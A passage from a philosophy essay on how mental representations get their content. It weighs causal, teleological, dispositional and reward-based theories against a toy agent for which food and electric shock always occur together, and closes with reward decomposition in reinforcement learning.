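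For colour, Balthazar argues that the solution fails even with a varied history. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how brightly the surface is lit, how much of that light it reflects, and the air or water in between. White paper that reflects 90% of 100 units of light sends out 90 units, and so does grey paper that reflects 30% of 300 units. The visual system has to work out from those 90 units which paper reflected them. Balthazar draws on the physics and chemistry of these processes to argue that all the normal cases do share some proximal stimulation, and that the content therefore remains indeterminate.

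Martínez, in a review of *A Mark of the Mental*, adds an argument from information theory, which is close to Roche and Sober's about the dog and its retinal image. Let D be the visible features of a worm, L the light at the toad's eye and T the firing of its neurons, and suppose that D affects T only through L. We can split the mutual information between T and the other two in either order:

I(T; L) + I(T; D given L) = I(T; D) + I(T; L given D)

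The second term is zero because L screens off D, and the last term cannot be negative. Therefore I(T; L) is at least as great as I(T; D), which means the neurons carry at least as much information about the light as about the worm.

This does not refute Neander directly, since by "information" she just means causation. But it creates a problem when she excludes "toad food" on the ground that the toad can only approximately distinguish food from other things. If what matters is how well the neurons discriminate, they will discriminate the light at least as well as the worm. Martínez also points out that what we count as the cause depends on context. Lettvin and colleagues described their frog as having a system for detecting an accessible bug, and in some contexts it is natural to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look.

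### Mistakes, and contents that cannot be causes

On Neander's theory, a frog's vision makes no mistake when the frog snaps at a pellet, even if the frog then spits it out. Many people feel that the frog has made a mistake, but this conclusion seems acceptable if the theory is only about vision, since a correct visual signal can still lead to a bad outcome for the frog. The theory still allows for mistakes in healthy animals. For example, a human state that means red is wrong when a colour-contrast illusion produces it in response to something that isn't red.

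Neander's theory has more trouble allowing for a more radical kind of error. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, asks us to take seriously the possibility that nothing has any colour. Our experiences of red would then misrepresent the world, always in the same way. Neander's theory rules this out, because a property that nothing has could never have caused anything, so selection could not have favoured our ancestors for responding to it. The experience would have to represent whatever did cause it. A defender of the theory may accept this, but it is odd for a theory of content to settle in advance whether objects are coloured.

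A thought can be about something that could not have caused it, such as tomorrow. Neander's theory avoids this counterexample because it covers only perception, but she still has to explain how thoughts get their contents from perceptual representations.

Todd Ganson and E. J. Green have found problems in perception for theories that start from what triggers a representation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ganson argues that the visual system estimates distance partly from cues that correlate with distance but aren't effects of it. For instance, where two surfaces meet in an image, the one whose outline bulges outwards is usually nearer, but being nearer doesn't make it bulge. If the visual system uses the outline to represent which surface is nearer, the surface's being nearer plays no part in causing that representation.

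We seem to see one object move from one region of space to the next. Green objects that, under the causal requirement as Neander states it, our visual states would represent only that something is in the first region and then that something is in the second. That would be a strange result for a theory whose main example is an animal that detects moving prey.

### Functions of covarying

These cases suggest returning to correlation and using functions to limit it. Collier proposes that R represents C if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing R so that it covaries with C. C need not cause R, as long as the probability of C differs depending on whether R occurs and selection favoured the system for this covariation.

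On Neander's theory, the magnetosomes in magnetic bacteria could not represent the absence of oxygen in the sediment, because that absence doesn't make the magnetic field point downwards. Collier's theory allows them to represent it, because selection favoured magnetosomes for varying with the absence of oxygen.

On Collier's theory, the toad's neurons have two contents, "wormlike thing" and "prey". Selection favoured the neurons because they fired in the presence of prey often enough to make snapping worthwhile, and also because they did this by responding to wormlike things. Collier imagines a habitat where all and only prey are brown. Some toads there detect prey by its colour and others by its shape and movement, and both kinds catch the same number of prey. If colour detectors take more resources to grow and maintain, the toads that detect shape and movement will do better, so covarying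 with wormlike things makes its own contribution to fitness.

At the feeding site, selection favoured R for varying with the food and for varying with the disc, because R tracked the food by tracking the disc. It did not favour R for varying with the shock. R therefore means both "blue disc" and "food". At a site with a painted disc and no food, the content "blue disc" is true and the content "food" is false.

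Collier does not regard this as indeterminacy, because the two contents explain different things. "Wormlike" explains how the toad's visual circuit works, and "prey" explains why it makes sense for the toad to snap. When you look at a barometer and pick up an umbrella, the needle's position may cause you to do it, but we explain your action by saying that you expect rain.

A defender of Neander can answer that you have two states, one about the needle and one about the rain, while the toad has only one. We can explain why snapping makes sense by saying that the toad detected something wormlike and that wormlike things are usually prey. That they are usually prey is a fact about the toad's surroundings, which the toad doesn't have to represent. Magnetosomes can likewise help bacteria without representing anything about oxygen. Collier's argument therefore depends on whether an explanation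 of why a behaviour is appropriate has to cite the content of a representation or only its history.

Human colour vision is a harder case for Collier. It may have evolved because it helped our primate ancestors find ripe fruit. If so, the states by which we see red might have to mean "ripe fruit" as well as "red", which is difficult to believe. Collier replies that the toad's neurons connect directly to cells in the medulla that trigger snapping and other hunting movements, and that no other cells have the function of tracking whether prey is present. Our red-detecting cells are not tied so closely to any one action, and we also judge ripeness by smell and touch. These cells may have lost the function of tracking fruit, if they ever had it. This reply is plausible, but it makes the second content depend on what the rest of the animal does with the signal, which is where Millikan's theory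 starts.

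## Dispositional theories and behaviour in untried cases

Even if nobody ever cuts the power to the floor of the enclosure, there may still be a fact about what the agent would do at a site with food and no shock, just as a glass can be fragile although nobody ever drops it. Dispositional theories of content rely on such facts. When two conditions coincide throughout an agent's life, there may still be possible cases, which never occur, where one would hold without the other. On these theories, what the agent is disposed to do in those cases helps to make its state about one condition and not the other.

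### Swampman and functions without history

A thought experiment that Donald Davidson published in 1987 gives one reason to prefer dispositions to history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and by chance turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy, Swampman, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and moves into Davidson's house. If functions come from past selection, none of Swampman's organs has a function, and teleosemantics implies that none of his states is about anything. Davidson agreed that Swampman would have no thoughts, at least at first, but many philosophers find this hard to believe. If lightning made a copy of the agent in the enclosure, the copy would walk to the next disc just as the original does, and it is tempting to explain both walks in the same way.

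Bence Nanay keeps functions but doesn't base them on the past. Roughly, he holds that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness in possible cases close to the actual one. If food and shock occurred separately, approaching would benefit the agent only where there was food. So the function of approaching is to get food, as on the historical account, and the agent's copy has the same functions as the agent.

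Nanay's proposal still leaves a choice between the disc, which triggers R, and the food, which makes the response useful. It also needs a way to decide which possible cases are close. If the close cases included many in which the shocks were beneficial and the food was worthless, the function of approaching would be to get shocks.

### Belief and desire defined together

Other dispositional theories do without functions. Robert Stalnaker gave a well-known pair of definitions in his 1984 book *Inquiry*, which Stanley discusses in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*:

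- An agent desires that P if it is disposed to do things that would tend to make P true, supposing that its beliefs were true.
- An agent believes that P if it is disposed to do things that would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing that P and its other beliefs were true.

Each definition mentions the state that the other defines. If we knew either what an agent believed or what it wanted, we could often work out the other from its behaviour. At the feeding site we know neither. Suppose the agent believes there is food at the disc and desires food. If the belief is true, walking to the disc will get it what it wants. The same holds if it believes there is a shock at the disc and desires a shock. Both combinations fit the definitions and predict that the agent will approach the same sites.

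Degrees of belief don't settle what the agent's representations are about. If the agent approaches whenever its confidence of finding something, multiplied by the value it places on that thing, exceeds the effort of walking there, then different combinations of confidence and value can produce the same behaviour. A confidence of 0.9 with a value of 3 and a confidence of 0.45 with a value of 6 both give 2.7, so the agent would act the same way in either case.

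Stalnaker did not expect these definitions to fix content by themselves. He thought that a state's role in action makes it a belief, while its causal connections with the world give it a determinate content. We can still ask how far dispositions to act would fix content without those connections.

### Dispositions that could remove the swap

The two combinations make different predictions about some untried cases. The table assumes that the agent can learn, knows what the levers do, and has no other relevant desires.

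| Untried case | Agent that wants food | Agent that wants a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Discs keep marking food with no shock | keeps coming | stops coming |
| Discs keep marking a shock with no food | stops coming | keeps coming |
| A lever would cut the power to the floor | has no reason to press it | has a reason not to press it |
| A lever would remove the food | has a reason not to press it | has no reason to press it |

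An agent that wants food and dislikes shocks would press the lever that cuts the power and then go and eat. This would be evidence that it represents both the food and the shock, though it wants only the food.

These dispositions seem to remove the swap, but only if we restrict what the agent can believe. Suppose it keeps visiting sites where the floor is dead. Someone could still say that it wants a shock and believes, despite every disappointment, that it will get one next time. Stalnaker's two definitions allow this because they don't require beliefs to respond to evidence.

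David Lewis's theory adds the requirement that the correct assignment of beliefs and desires make the agent as rational as possible, given its sensory evidence and dispositions to act. An agent that never learns from its disappointments is less rational than one that wants food, so "food" is the better interpretation.

In *Representation and Rationality*, Buchanan and Dogramaci argue that this is still not enough. They let a theorist consider what a man, Karl, would do if he saw an ice cream, but not what he would do if he believed that green emeralds were valuable. The theory is supposed to explain what makes it true that Karl has any beliefs, so it can't start by stipulating some.

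Suppose Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and this evidence permits him either to believe the next one will be green or to remain undecided. One possible Karl believes it and goes looking for more because he loves green emeralds. Another is undecided and goes looking because he loves both green and blue ones. Buchanan and Dogramaci think the two Karls could share all their dispositions to act. This is doubtful, since we would expect the believer to accept worse odds in a bet on green. But they also argue more generally that rationality in action rules out only certain combinations of belief and desire, so for nearly any belief the evidence permits, we can find desires that make sense of what Karl does.

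Adam Pautz, who defends a version of Lewis's theory, adds that it is rational for someone in pain to want the pain to stop. This would count against attributing a desire for shocks to the agent, if shocks hurt it. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that Pautz's constraint doesn't settle how strong the desire to stop the pain should be, and that it doesn't apply to creatures that never feel pain. The desire's strength hardly matters at the feeding site, because even a weak wish to avoid shocks is a reason not to approach for the sake of one. The second objection is more serious, because the description of the agent doesn't imply that it feels anything.

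Some dispositional theories include dispositions to feel as well as to behave. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, call a theory "wide" if it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences and "narrow" if it does not. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a wide theory in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, which associates each belief with an indefinitely long list of dispositions. On such a theory, the agent's disappointment at finding a live floor and no food might count in favour of "food", but no single reaction would be decisive.

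### A goal for every deterministic policy

A complete list of an agent's dispositions to act is still compatible with many goals. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe an agent by its policy, which gives the probability of each next action after every possible sequence of actions and sensory inputs, so it covers untried cases as well as actual ones.

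One way to attribute beliefs and a goal to an agent is to pair its policy with an imagined environment, which represents both what the agent believes about the world and what it wants. The environment responds to each action with a sensory input and with a signal of success or failure that the agent cannot observe. A policy is optimal for the environment if no other policy gives a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

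McGregor and colleagues show that a policy is the only optimal one for some environment and goal if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses actions at random. The formal proof is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*.

Every deterministic policy has such a goal, as a simple construction shows. Imagine an environment that supplies every possible sensory input at random and tosses a fair coin each time the agent does what the policy prescribes. If the agent does anything else, the tosses stop permanently. The goal is for at least one toss to land heads. An agent that always follows the policy achieves this with probability 1. An agent that first departs from the policy at its tenth action gets only nine tosses, so its probability of success is 1 − (1/2)⁹ = 511/512. Any possible departure lowers the probability of success, so no other policy is optimal.

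McGregor and colleagues write that many environments and goals will generally fit a given policy, and that these may differ greatly in kind. The coin construction alone gives infinitely many, because the coin could have any probability of heads between 0 and 1. But the goals in that construction are all much alike, and amount to wanting to do whatever one would do anyway. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such a description will rarely be a useful explanation of a real agent, but they don't yet have a way to rank better descriptions above worse ones.

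If food and shock always occur together in the imagined environment, "get food" and "get a shock" produce the same success signals, so the framework treats them as one goal. If one can occur without the other there, the agent's dispositions at a dead floor become relevant. But whatever a deterministic agent is disposed to do at a dead floor, some combination of beliefs and goal makes that behaviour optimal.

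Part of the problem is that the imagined environment need not resemble the real one. In inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring goals from behaviour, researchers usually start with information about the agent's actual environment. This rules out some goals, but often more than one still fits the behaviour. Stalnaker instead ties beliefs to the real world by adding a condition about their causes.

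### What would cause the state under ideal conditions

On Stalnaker's full theory, if an agent believes that P, it is in a state that, under optimal conditions, it would be in only if P were true, and because P (or something that entails P) was true. Dennis Stampe had proposed a causal theory of this general kind in 1977, and saw that he might need to mention normal conditions or functions to allow for mistakes. Such a theory can explain Joan's mistake about the fox if the light was bad, because in good light only cats would cause her state.

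The appeal to optimal conditions is less useful at the feeding site. If optimal conditions are bright light and a healthy eye, a disc painted on bare ground will set off R in those conditions, and R will mean "blue disc". A theorist could get "food" by adding that conditions are optimal only where discs mark food, but another could get "shock" by adding that they are optimal only where discs mark live floors. Nothing about seeing well favours either addition.

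The theorist also cannot define optimal conditions as those in which the agent makes no mistakes, because a theory of this kind must specify the conditions without mentioning meanings or beliefs, a requirement Stanley quotes from Barry Loewer. A definition in terms of benefit would meet this requirement. If conditions are optimal when responding to R benefits the agent, they must include food, because a shock alone does not benefit it. But content would then depend on whether the response is useful, as it does on Millikan's theory, and no longer just on what would cause the state.

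### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to explain mistakes without appealing to ideal conditions or functions. He proposed that a mistaken cause of a state depends on the correct cause in a way that the correct cause doesn't depend on it. In Joan's case, this requires two counterfactuals to be true:

1. If cats did not cause the state, small foxes would not cause it either.
2. If small foxes did not cause the state, cats would still cause it.

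Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. Foxes set off Joan's state only because they look like cats, so on his theory the state means "cat". The theory can also apply to Swampman, since it concerns what would cause his states, not how he came to have them.

For R to mean "food" and not "shock", the corresponding counterfactuals would have to be true:

1. If food did not cause R, shocks would not cause R either.
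2. If shocks did not cause R, food would still cause R.

Suppose both food and shocks cause R, because the builder puts a disc wherever there is food and a live floor. Making the agent blind to discs would break the link between food and R, but it would also break the link between shocks and R, so each link depends on the other. If the builder instead ignored the food and marked only the live floors, the food link would break but shocks would still cause R, so the shock link doesn't depend on the food link. Neither change gives us a reason to say that R is about food rather than shock.

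The theory favours the disc over both of them. Food would not cause R if discs did not, but discs would still cause R if food stopped doing so because the builder no longer marked it. The theory therefore implies that R means "blue disc".

The same reasoning seems to imply that R is about the disc's image in the agent's eye rather than the disc itself, because a disc in thick fog produces no image and so does not cause R. Fodor answered that many different images can cause a state like Joan's, so the link between cats and her state doesn't depend on any particular image. Like Schulte's appeal to constancy, this answer doesn't work for an agent that always sees the disc from the same ledge in the same light.

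Critics have also asked what makes Fodor's counterfactuals true. It would be circular to answer that the link between foxes and Joan's state depends on the link between cats and that state because the state means "cat". Fodor thought his theory only needed the dependence to exist, whatever produced it, as long as we can describe it without mentioning content. This avoids the circle but gives us little guidance about which changes to imagine when we test the counterfactuals, and the result at the feeding site depends on which changes we imagine.

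### Errors the agent can detect and correct

Fodor (1990) observed that he sometimes swats at something that only looks like a fly but can recover from the mistake, whereas a frog will go on snapping at pellets forever. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) bases content on this ability to recover. On this theory, a representation's content is whatever property error-correcting learning in the agent's environment is systematically likely to make it indicate better, if the representation changes at all.

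Buckner's main example of such learning is a model of the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory. The model predicts its next sensory input, compares the prediction with the actual input, and adjusts its connections to make similar errors less likely. Suppose a plastic decoy activates an agent's duck representation. The agent expects quacking and feathers but finds neither. It may then give more weight to quacking and less to features that ducks and decoys share, such as floating.

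In this process, the agent only has to notice that there was no quacking. The process would be circular if the agent had to be told that no duck was present. Noticing the absence of quacking requires simpler representations, and Buckner thinks that their contents can come from evolution or simple conditioning.

The theory allows content to go beyond what an agent can currently distinguish. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. Buckner argues that her representation was already about cats, because children who make this mistake reliably learn to tell cats from tigers. If frogs can't learn from their mistakes with pellets, their signals have no content of this kind, though they may have the simpler kind.

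Like Dretske's appeal to learning, Buckner's theory can exclude the blue disc at the feeding site if the agent would learn to rely on a better sign of food.

Food and shock are harder to separate. As long as the agent never finds one without the other, it makes no errors that would lead it to distinguish them. The model also tends to merge representations that predict the same outcomes, because it has limited resources. Buckner quotes William James, who asked whether we would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.

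Letting the floor fail now and then would produce errors, but these would not favour food over the shock. Suppose that at every disc the agent predicts food with probability 0.9 and a shock with probability 0.9. At a site with food alone, the squared error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for the food and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 for the shock. At a site with a shock alone, it is 0.81 for the food and 0.01 for the shock. A missing shock produces as large an error as a missing meal, so learning might well split R into two representations, which Buckner's theory allows. To count only the missing meal as a failure, we would need to consider what the agent finds good or bad, as reward-based theories of desire do.

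An advantage of Buckner's theory is that it suggests what to test. Experimenters can give an animal repeated evidence of a mistake and see whether its responses change.

### Kripke's challenge

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a problem that threatens all these theories. Suppose you have never added a number larger than 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and answer 125. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus". Quus gives the ordinary sum if neither number is larger than 57, and otherwise gives 5. Your earlier answers fit both functions, because plus and quus coincide in every case you have tried, as food and shock do for the agent.

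The natural reply is that you were disposed all along to answer 125. Kripke objected that your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you are not disposed to give their sums. Your dispositions therefore also fit a function that differs from addition only for those numbers. This objection matters less for R, because the agent could easily visit sites with food alone, a shock alone or neither. But the agent's dispositions can't exclude every contrived content, such as "food, or an empty site too far away to reach".

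You are also disposed to make mistakes. If "plus" means whatever function fits your answers, and you tend to forget to carry, then the answers you get by forgetting to carry are correct. Likewise, if R means whatever would set it off, the agent is right about a disc painted on bare ground. Papic (2026), in *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, follows Kripke in arguing that refinements such as counting only the answers you would give when well rested and with plenty of time either assume the correct answer in advance or fail to give the term the right extension. Fodor's theory avoids this dilemma because it picks out mistakes by their dependence on other causes, but it too implies that the agent is right about the painted disc.

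Dispositions may also change when the agent meets the new case. The agent will probably walk to the first disc that marks a dead floor, but after ten such visits it may behave differently. Stalnaker's definitions depend on how the agent is disposed to act now, while Buckner's theory depends on the revisions that learning is likely to produce. A critic can object that the agent has acquired a new representation by then, so its later behaviour is no evidence of what R meant before. Buckner accepts that a very unlikely series of revisions could change a representation's content, but holds that the most likely ones show what it was about all along.

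Papic derives three requirements from Kripke's argument. A theory of content must give representations the right extensions, account for their normativity, and do both without relying on states that already have content. Papic interprets the second requirement modestly: a theory must explain how a representation can be correct or incorrect, but not why anyone ought to use it in a particular way. After arguing briefly against dispositional theories, Papic examines causal theories of reference, teleosemantics and theories based on conscious experience in more detail, and concludes that none of them has explained what gives representations their content. But Papic thinks that Kripke's argument does not rule out a successful future theory.

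A dispositionalist's best reply is probably to include dispositions to correct oneself. If you forget to carry when adding, you will usually withdraw your answer after counting out the total, and an agent that learns to ignore painted discs has in effect withdrawn its earlier response to them. We can then identify many mistakes as responses the agent would give up, without first deciding what its state means. Some people, however, would go on making the same mistake no matter how often they checked. Buckner answers that agents which can never improve don't have the more ambitious contents. The appeal to self-correction also depends on simpler representations that register the failed predictions, so it meets Papic's third requirement only if another theory can explain the content of those representations.

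This reply also gives up part of what made dispositions attractive in Swampman's case. Suppose we put two physically identical agents in separate enclosures, one where half the floors are dead and one where every floor is live. On Buckner's definition, R may differ in content between them before either takes a step, because they are likely to learn different things.

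## What an agent desires when reward and harm coincide

The agent's behaviour in the enclosure fits a desire for shocks as well as it fits a desire for food, as long as we adjust the meaning of R to match. A theory that derives the content of beliefs from desires therefore needs an independent account of what the agent desires.

### Success semantics

Success semantics is the theory that a belief's content is the condition under which acting on the belief would satisfy the agent's desires. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in 1927, and J. T. Whyte developed it in the 1990s. Suppose you want ice cream and a belief sends you to the fridge. The trip will satisfy your desire if there is ice cream in the fridge, so the belief's content is that there is ice cream in the fridge. The belief's usual causes don't determine its content. Papineau points out in *Is Representation Rife?* that you may be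 a forgetful person whose belief comes from what was in the fridge some time ago.

If the agent wants food, walking to a disc will succeed if there is food there, so R means food. But in the enclosure an electrified floor also guarantees food, because the two always occur together. The theory therefore has to require that the condition guarantee success in other possible cases too, including a site with an electrified floor and no food.

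Most actions depend on several beliefs, so the truth of one does not guarantee success if another is false. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau compares assigning truth conditions to solving simultaneous equations. We look for truth conditions for all the agent's beliefs at once, such that its actions succeed whenever every belief behind them is true.

The same approach can handle a belief that serves several desires. Suppose the agent wants food when it is hungry and a shock when parasites bother it, and R sends it to the disc in both cases. These trips all succeed only if the disc provides both food and a shock, so R means "food and shock". Millikan's procedure gave R a separate content for each consumer, but here one content has to serve every desire. Papineau makes a similar point about the kimu. Their state B could mean that there are no snorf if they used it only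 to get away from snorf, but it might well mean red if they also used it to find apples and avoid blood.

An action can fail even when all the beliefs behind it are true, because of something the agent has no beliefs about, such as a lack of oxygen. Bence Nanay therefore suggested that true beliefs only make success more probable, and *Success Semantics*, a thesis that defends the theory, adopts this suggestion. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that the revisions by Nanay and by Dokic and Engel leave the theory's problems unsolved. At the feeding site, a live floor also makes a meal more probable, so the weaker requirement brings back the problem of how many sites of each kind to count.

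The more basic problem is that success semantics explains the contents of beliefs by assuming that desires already have contents. A definition of desire like Stalnaker's relies in turn on the contents of beliefs, so something else has to fix what the agent desires. Papineau compares using the two definitions together to solving one equation with two unknowns.

### The effect a desire was selected to produce

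Papineau holds that a desire is for the effect that explains why selection favoured it, or favoured the ability to form it. The selection may be by evolution or by learning, which preserves a desire because its results were rewarding. Selection favoured the desire that leads the agent to the discs because that desire brought food, despite the shocks. So the agent desires food, and by success semantics R means food.

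The desire has a chain of useful effects, however. It moves the agent's legs, brings it to a disc, puts food in its mouth, nourishes it and helps it leave offspring. To choose one of these, Papineau borrows an idea from Neander about malfunction. Lungs help get oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles get none, the heart may be at fault. If the blood in the lungs takes up no oxygen, the lungs themselves have failed, so their specific function is to oxygenate the blood. Similarly, a desire for sex has fulfilled its function once there is sex, even if infertility prevents conception, and a desire for water has done so once there is water in the body, even if the stomach then fails to absorb it. The agent's desire would have fulfilled its function once the agent gets the food.

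Papineau also explains why natural selection would produce desires with such limited aims. Our ancestors could seldom have worked out which action would leave them the most offspring. Food, warmth and sex were easier goals, and pursuing them usually led to offspring anyway.

It is less clear that Neander's test stops the chain at food and not earlier. Suppose someone paints a disc on bare ground, and the agent walks there and finds nothing. The desire seems to have worked perfectly, since it got the agent moving. Papineau thinks that a healthy trait can malfunction simply because its surroundings are unhelpful, so for him the painter's interference would not show that the desire worked properly. But R was also false, and R is part of the agent, as the stomach is. If a faulty stomach shows that absorbing water is not the desire's specific function, a false belief should show the same about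 getting food. We could say that the specific function is what the desire achieves when the agent's beliefs are true, but the theory was meant to explain the truth of beliefs in terms of desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Schulte for doubts about whether specific functions fully solve the problem.

The agent might not have desires at all. Papineau would accept a simple system of drives and sensory states that trigger behaviour in combination, but a frog lacks even this. It has separate channels for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping from threats, and damage to its visual system can disable one and spare the others. Papineau once thought it might be enough if a frog stopped snapping when it was full, but he now thinks this is irrelevant. If R only triggers approach, the agent is like the frog, and we have to start from the function of the approach mechanism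 instead of a desire.

### New desires and useful mistakes

Critics have offered several counterexamples to Papineau's account of desire. In one, John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Nobody has had this desire before, so selection cannot have favoured it for its results. A desire to die has never been rewarded. People also want sunny weather or wish they could change the past, and such desires can't help bring about what they are for.

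Papineau could reply that these desires are built from simpler parts. Once some basic beliefs and desires have contents, so do the concepts in them, and we can combine those concepts in new ways. An agent could then want food without a shock, even if neither it nor any of its ancestors ever had such a meal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply still needs to be worked out in detail. The reply is plausible for John, who has plenty of other thoughts about phones and trees. It works for the agent in the enclosure only if that agent already has separate concepts of food and shocks, and we don't know whether it does.

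Some beliefs seem to be useful because they are false. Natural selection may have disposed us to believe that we won't be injured in an unavoidable fight, so that we don't flinch. Papineau answers that such a belief has two purposes. Its special purpose is to keep us fighting, but its normal purpose, like that of any belief, is to guide us to what we want. If a coward joins a battle because he thinks he will be unharmed, and is then wounded, he has not got what he wanted.

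The agent could be in the coward's position. Suppose it dislikes shocks so much that it would rather go hungry than step on a live floor. Agents with this desire would starve, so selection might favour a false belief that the floors at marked sites are safe. The agent would then walk to the disc, eat, and get shocked. On Papineau's theory, the belief still means that the floor is safe, because only a safe floor would satisfy the desire. Every visit would be a biological success but would frustrate the agent's desire to avoid shocks.

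### What ends a desire and reinforces the act

Whyte relies on the agent's dispositions and not on its history, so a lightning-made copy of the agent would have the same desires as the original. His proposal covers what he calls basic desires. Such a desire is for a certain result if that result would:

1. make the desire stop influencing what the agent does; and
2. make the agent more likely to repeat whatever led to the result, the next time it has the desire.

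The second condition is needed because a hard blow to the stomach can end hunger, but people don't usually seek another blow.

Each visit to a disc gives the agent both food and a shock, ends its hunger, and makes it more likely to approach next time. Food without the shock would still have both effects, but a shock alone presumably would not. The agent therefore desires food on Whyte's account as well as on Papineau's.

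Whyte saw that a result can be what we want without meeting the two conditions. If someone slips cherries into your bag without your noticing, you have the cherries you wanted, but your desire for them continues. Conversely, if you want real cherries and eat convincing imitations, your desire will probably go away and you will return to the same shop. Whyte therefore added that the two conditions must still hold however much the agent's senses improve. With a sharper sense of taste, you would notice the imitations and remain unsatisfied.

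Anandi Hattiangadi objects that this is circular, because we can't tell what counts as an improvement without knowing what the agent wants. A defender could count any increase in the ability to tell things apart as an improvement, but sharper senses may change what we want. Someone who begins to taste slight differences in acidity may lose interest in most cherries, but that doesn't show they never wanted ordinary ones.

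A tasty pellet with no nutritional value raises the same problem at the feeding site. If eating it ends the agent's hunger and reinforces the approach, the agent seems to desire something tasty. On Papineau's account, the pellet frustrates the desire because selection never favoured eating pellets. Whyte's account gives that result only if an agent with better senses would refuse the pellet, and we can't tell whether it would without assuming that the agent wants nourishment.

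We can avoid the circle by limiting basic desires to the agent's own sensory states, such as a taste or the end of an itch. These can reinforce behaviour even if the agent doesn't first recognise that it has them. But then the agent's basic desire is for a taste, and food matters only because it produces that taste. This result is easier to accept for an itch than for hunger.

### Desires as states of the reward system

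Being disposed to bring something about may not be enough for wanting it. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. On Stalnaker's definition he wants the radios to be on, which seems wrong. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) explains how Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder avoid this result. They hold that to desire something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward, by responding to it with a particular kind of learning.

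The reward system continually calculates how much reward the agent is getting and how much it can expect next. The prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. If it is positive, the system raises the value it has stored for the thing in question, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did. Arpaly and Schroeder's example is Juan, a beginner at dancing, who matches his partner's step and sees her smile. If his brain responds with a positive error, the smile was a reward, probably because it was a sign of approval, which Juan desires for its own sake. He has this desire even when he is asleep, because it consists in how his reward system is organised, not in any single burst of activity.

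Pober thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong calculation of the two. He imagines Marge, who has never eaten frog legs and is disgusted by the thought of them. She tries some out of politeness and loves them. If desires depend on what the reward system would treat as a reward once received, she apparently wanted frog legs all along. Pober instead identifies desires with states that predict reward, so Marge acquires the desire only when her reward system starts to predict reward from frog legs.

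This choice matters for the moral responsibility of addicts. An addict's reward system consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder argue that this overprediction is an error and not a desire, so addictive behaviour doesn't come from the person's own desires and the person may be less responsible for it. If Pober is right that predictions of reward are desires, their argument fails.

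Arpaly and Schroeder propose that a punishment system runs in parallel with the reward system and underlies aversions. An agent with both systems could desire food and be averse to shocks, even if it always encountered them together. If it had only one system that received only the total of reward and punishment, it would be much harder to say what it desired.

### Food worth +5 and a shock worth −2

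Suppose the agent learns from rewards during its own life. A meal is worth +5 and a shock −2, and after each visit it receives only the sum, +3. A second agent lives in a similar enclosure where each marked site offers a drink worth +3 and nothing else. Both store a value for approaching a disc, which starts at 0, and after each visit they adjust it by half the prediction error:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (reward − old value)

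Both agents' values go from 0 to 1.5, then 2.25, then 2.625, and approach 3. If another activity is worth 2, both will eventually prefer the disc, and if it is worth 4, both will prefer the other activity. If they also explore in the same way, they will behave identically at every stage.

We can't recover the parts from the total. A total of 3 could come from food worth +5 and a shock worth −2, or from food worth +4 and a shock worth −1. It would also be 3 if the shock were worth +5 and the food −2, so the total doesn't even show which of the two was the harm.

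Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward, have studied a way to keep the parts separate. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gives an example from strategy games, where damage to an enemy is a positive reward and damage to an ally a negative one. If R_c(s, a) is the reward of type c for taking action a in situation s, the total reward is

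R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Let Q(s, a) be the reward that the agent can expect in the long run from taking that action. It is also a sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

An ordinary agent learns only Q. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that Q then gives no insight into the positive and negative factors behind a decision. An agent can instead learn a separate Q_c for each type of reward. These functions can share much of one neural network, and the agent still chooses actions by their sum.

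*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) shows what the separate parts make possible. Each part can have a weight, and changing the weights doesn't change what the parts predict. Suppose that the agent has injured its feet, so that shocks now count double:

| | Agent that learns the total | Agent that learns the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value of approaching | 3 | 5 for food, −2 for shock |
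| Choice if another activity is worth 2 | approach | approach |
| Choice if another activity is worth 4 | other activity | other activity |
| Value once shocks count double | still 3 until it learns otherwise | 5 − 4 = 1 at once |

To represent both outcomes, the agent needs at least two inner states that can change independently. Errors about food have to change one state, errors about shocks have to change the other, and both states have to affect what the agent does.

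Even if an observer can read both values off the agent's activity, the agent may not store them separately. The agent that learns the total stores only one number for each site, 3 for marked sites and 0 for the others. Multiplying that number by 5/3 gives the right value for the food at every site, and multiplying it by −2/3 gives the right value for the shock.

Having two states doesn't by itself settle what each is about. At every actual site, the value for shocks is −0.4 times the value for food, so each state correlates perfectly with both outcomes. The first state is connected with food because its errors come from a signal that eating produces. We can then apply Papineau's theory, or one that starts from causes, to each state, which is easier than finding two contents in one state.

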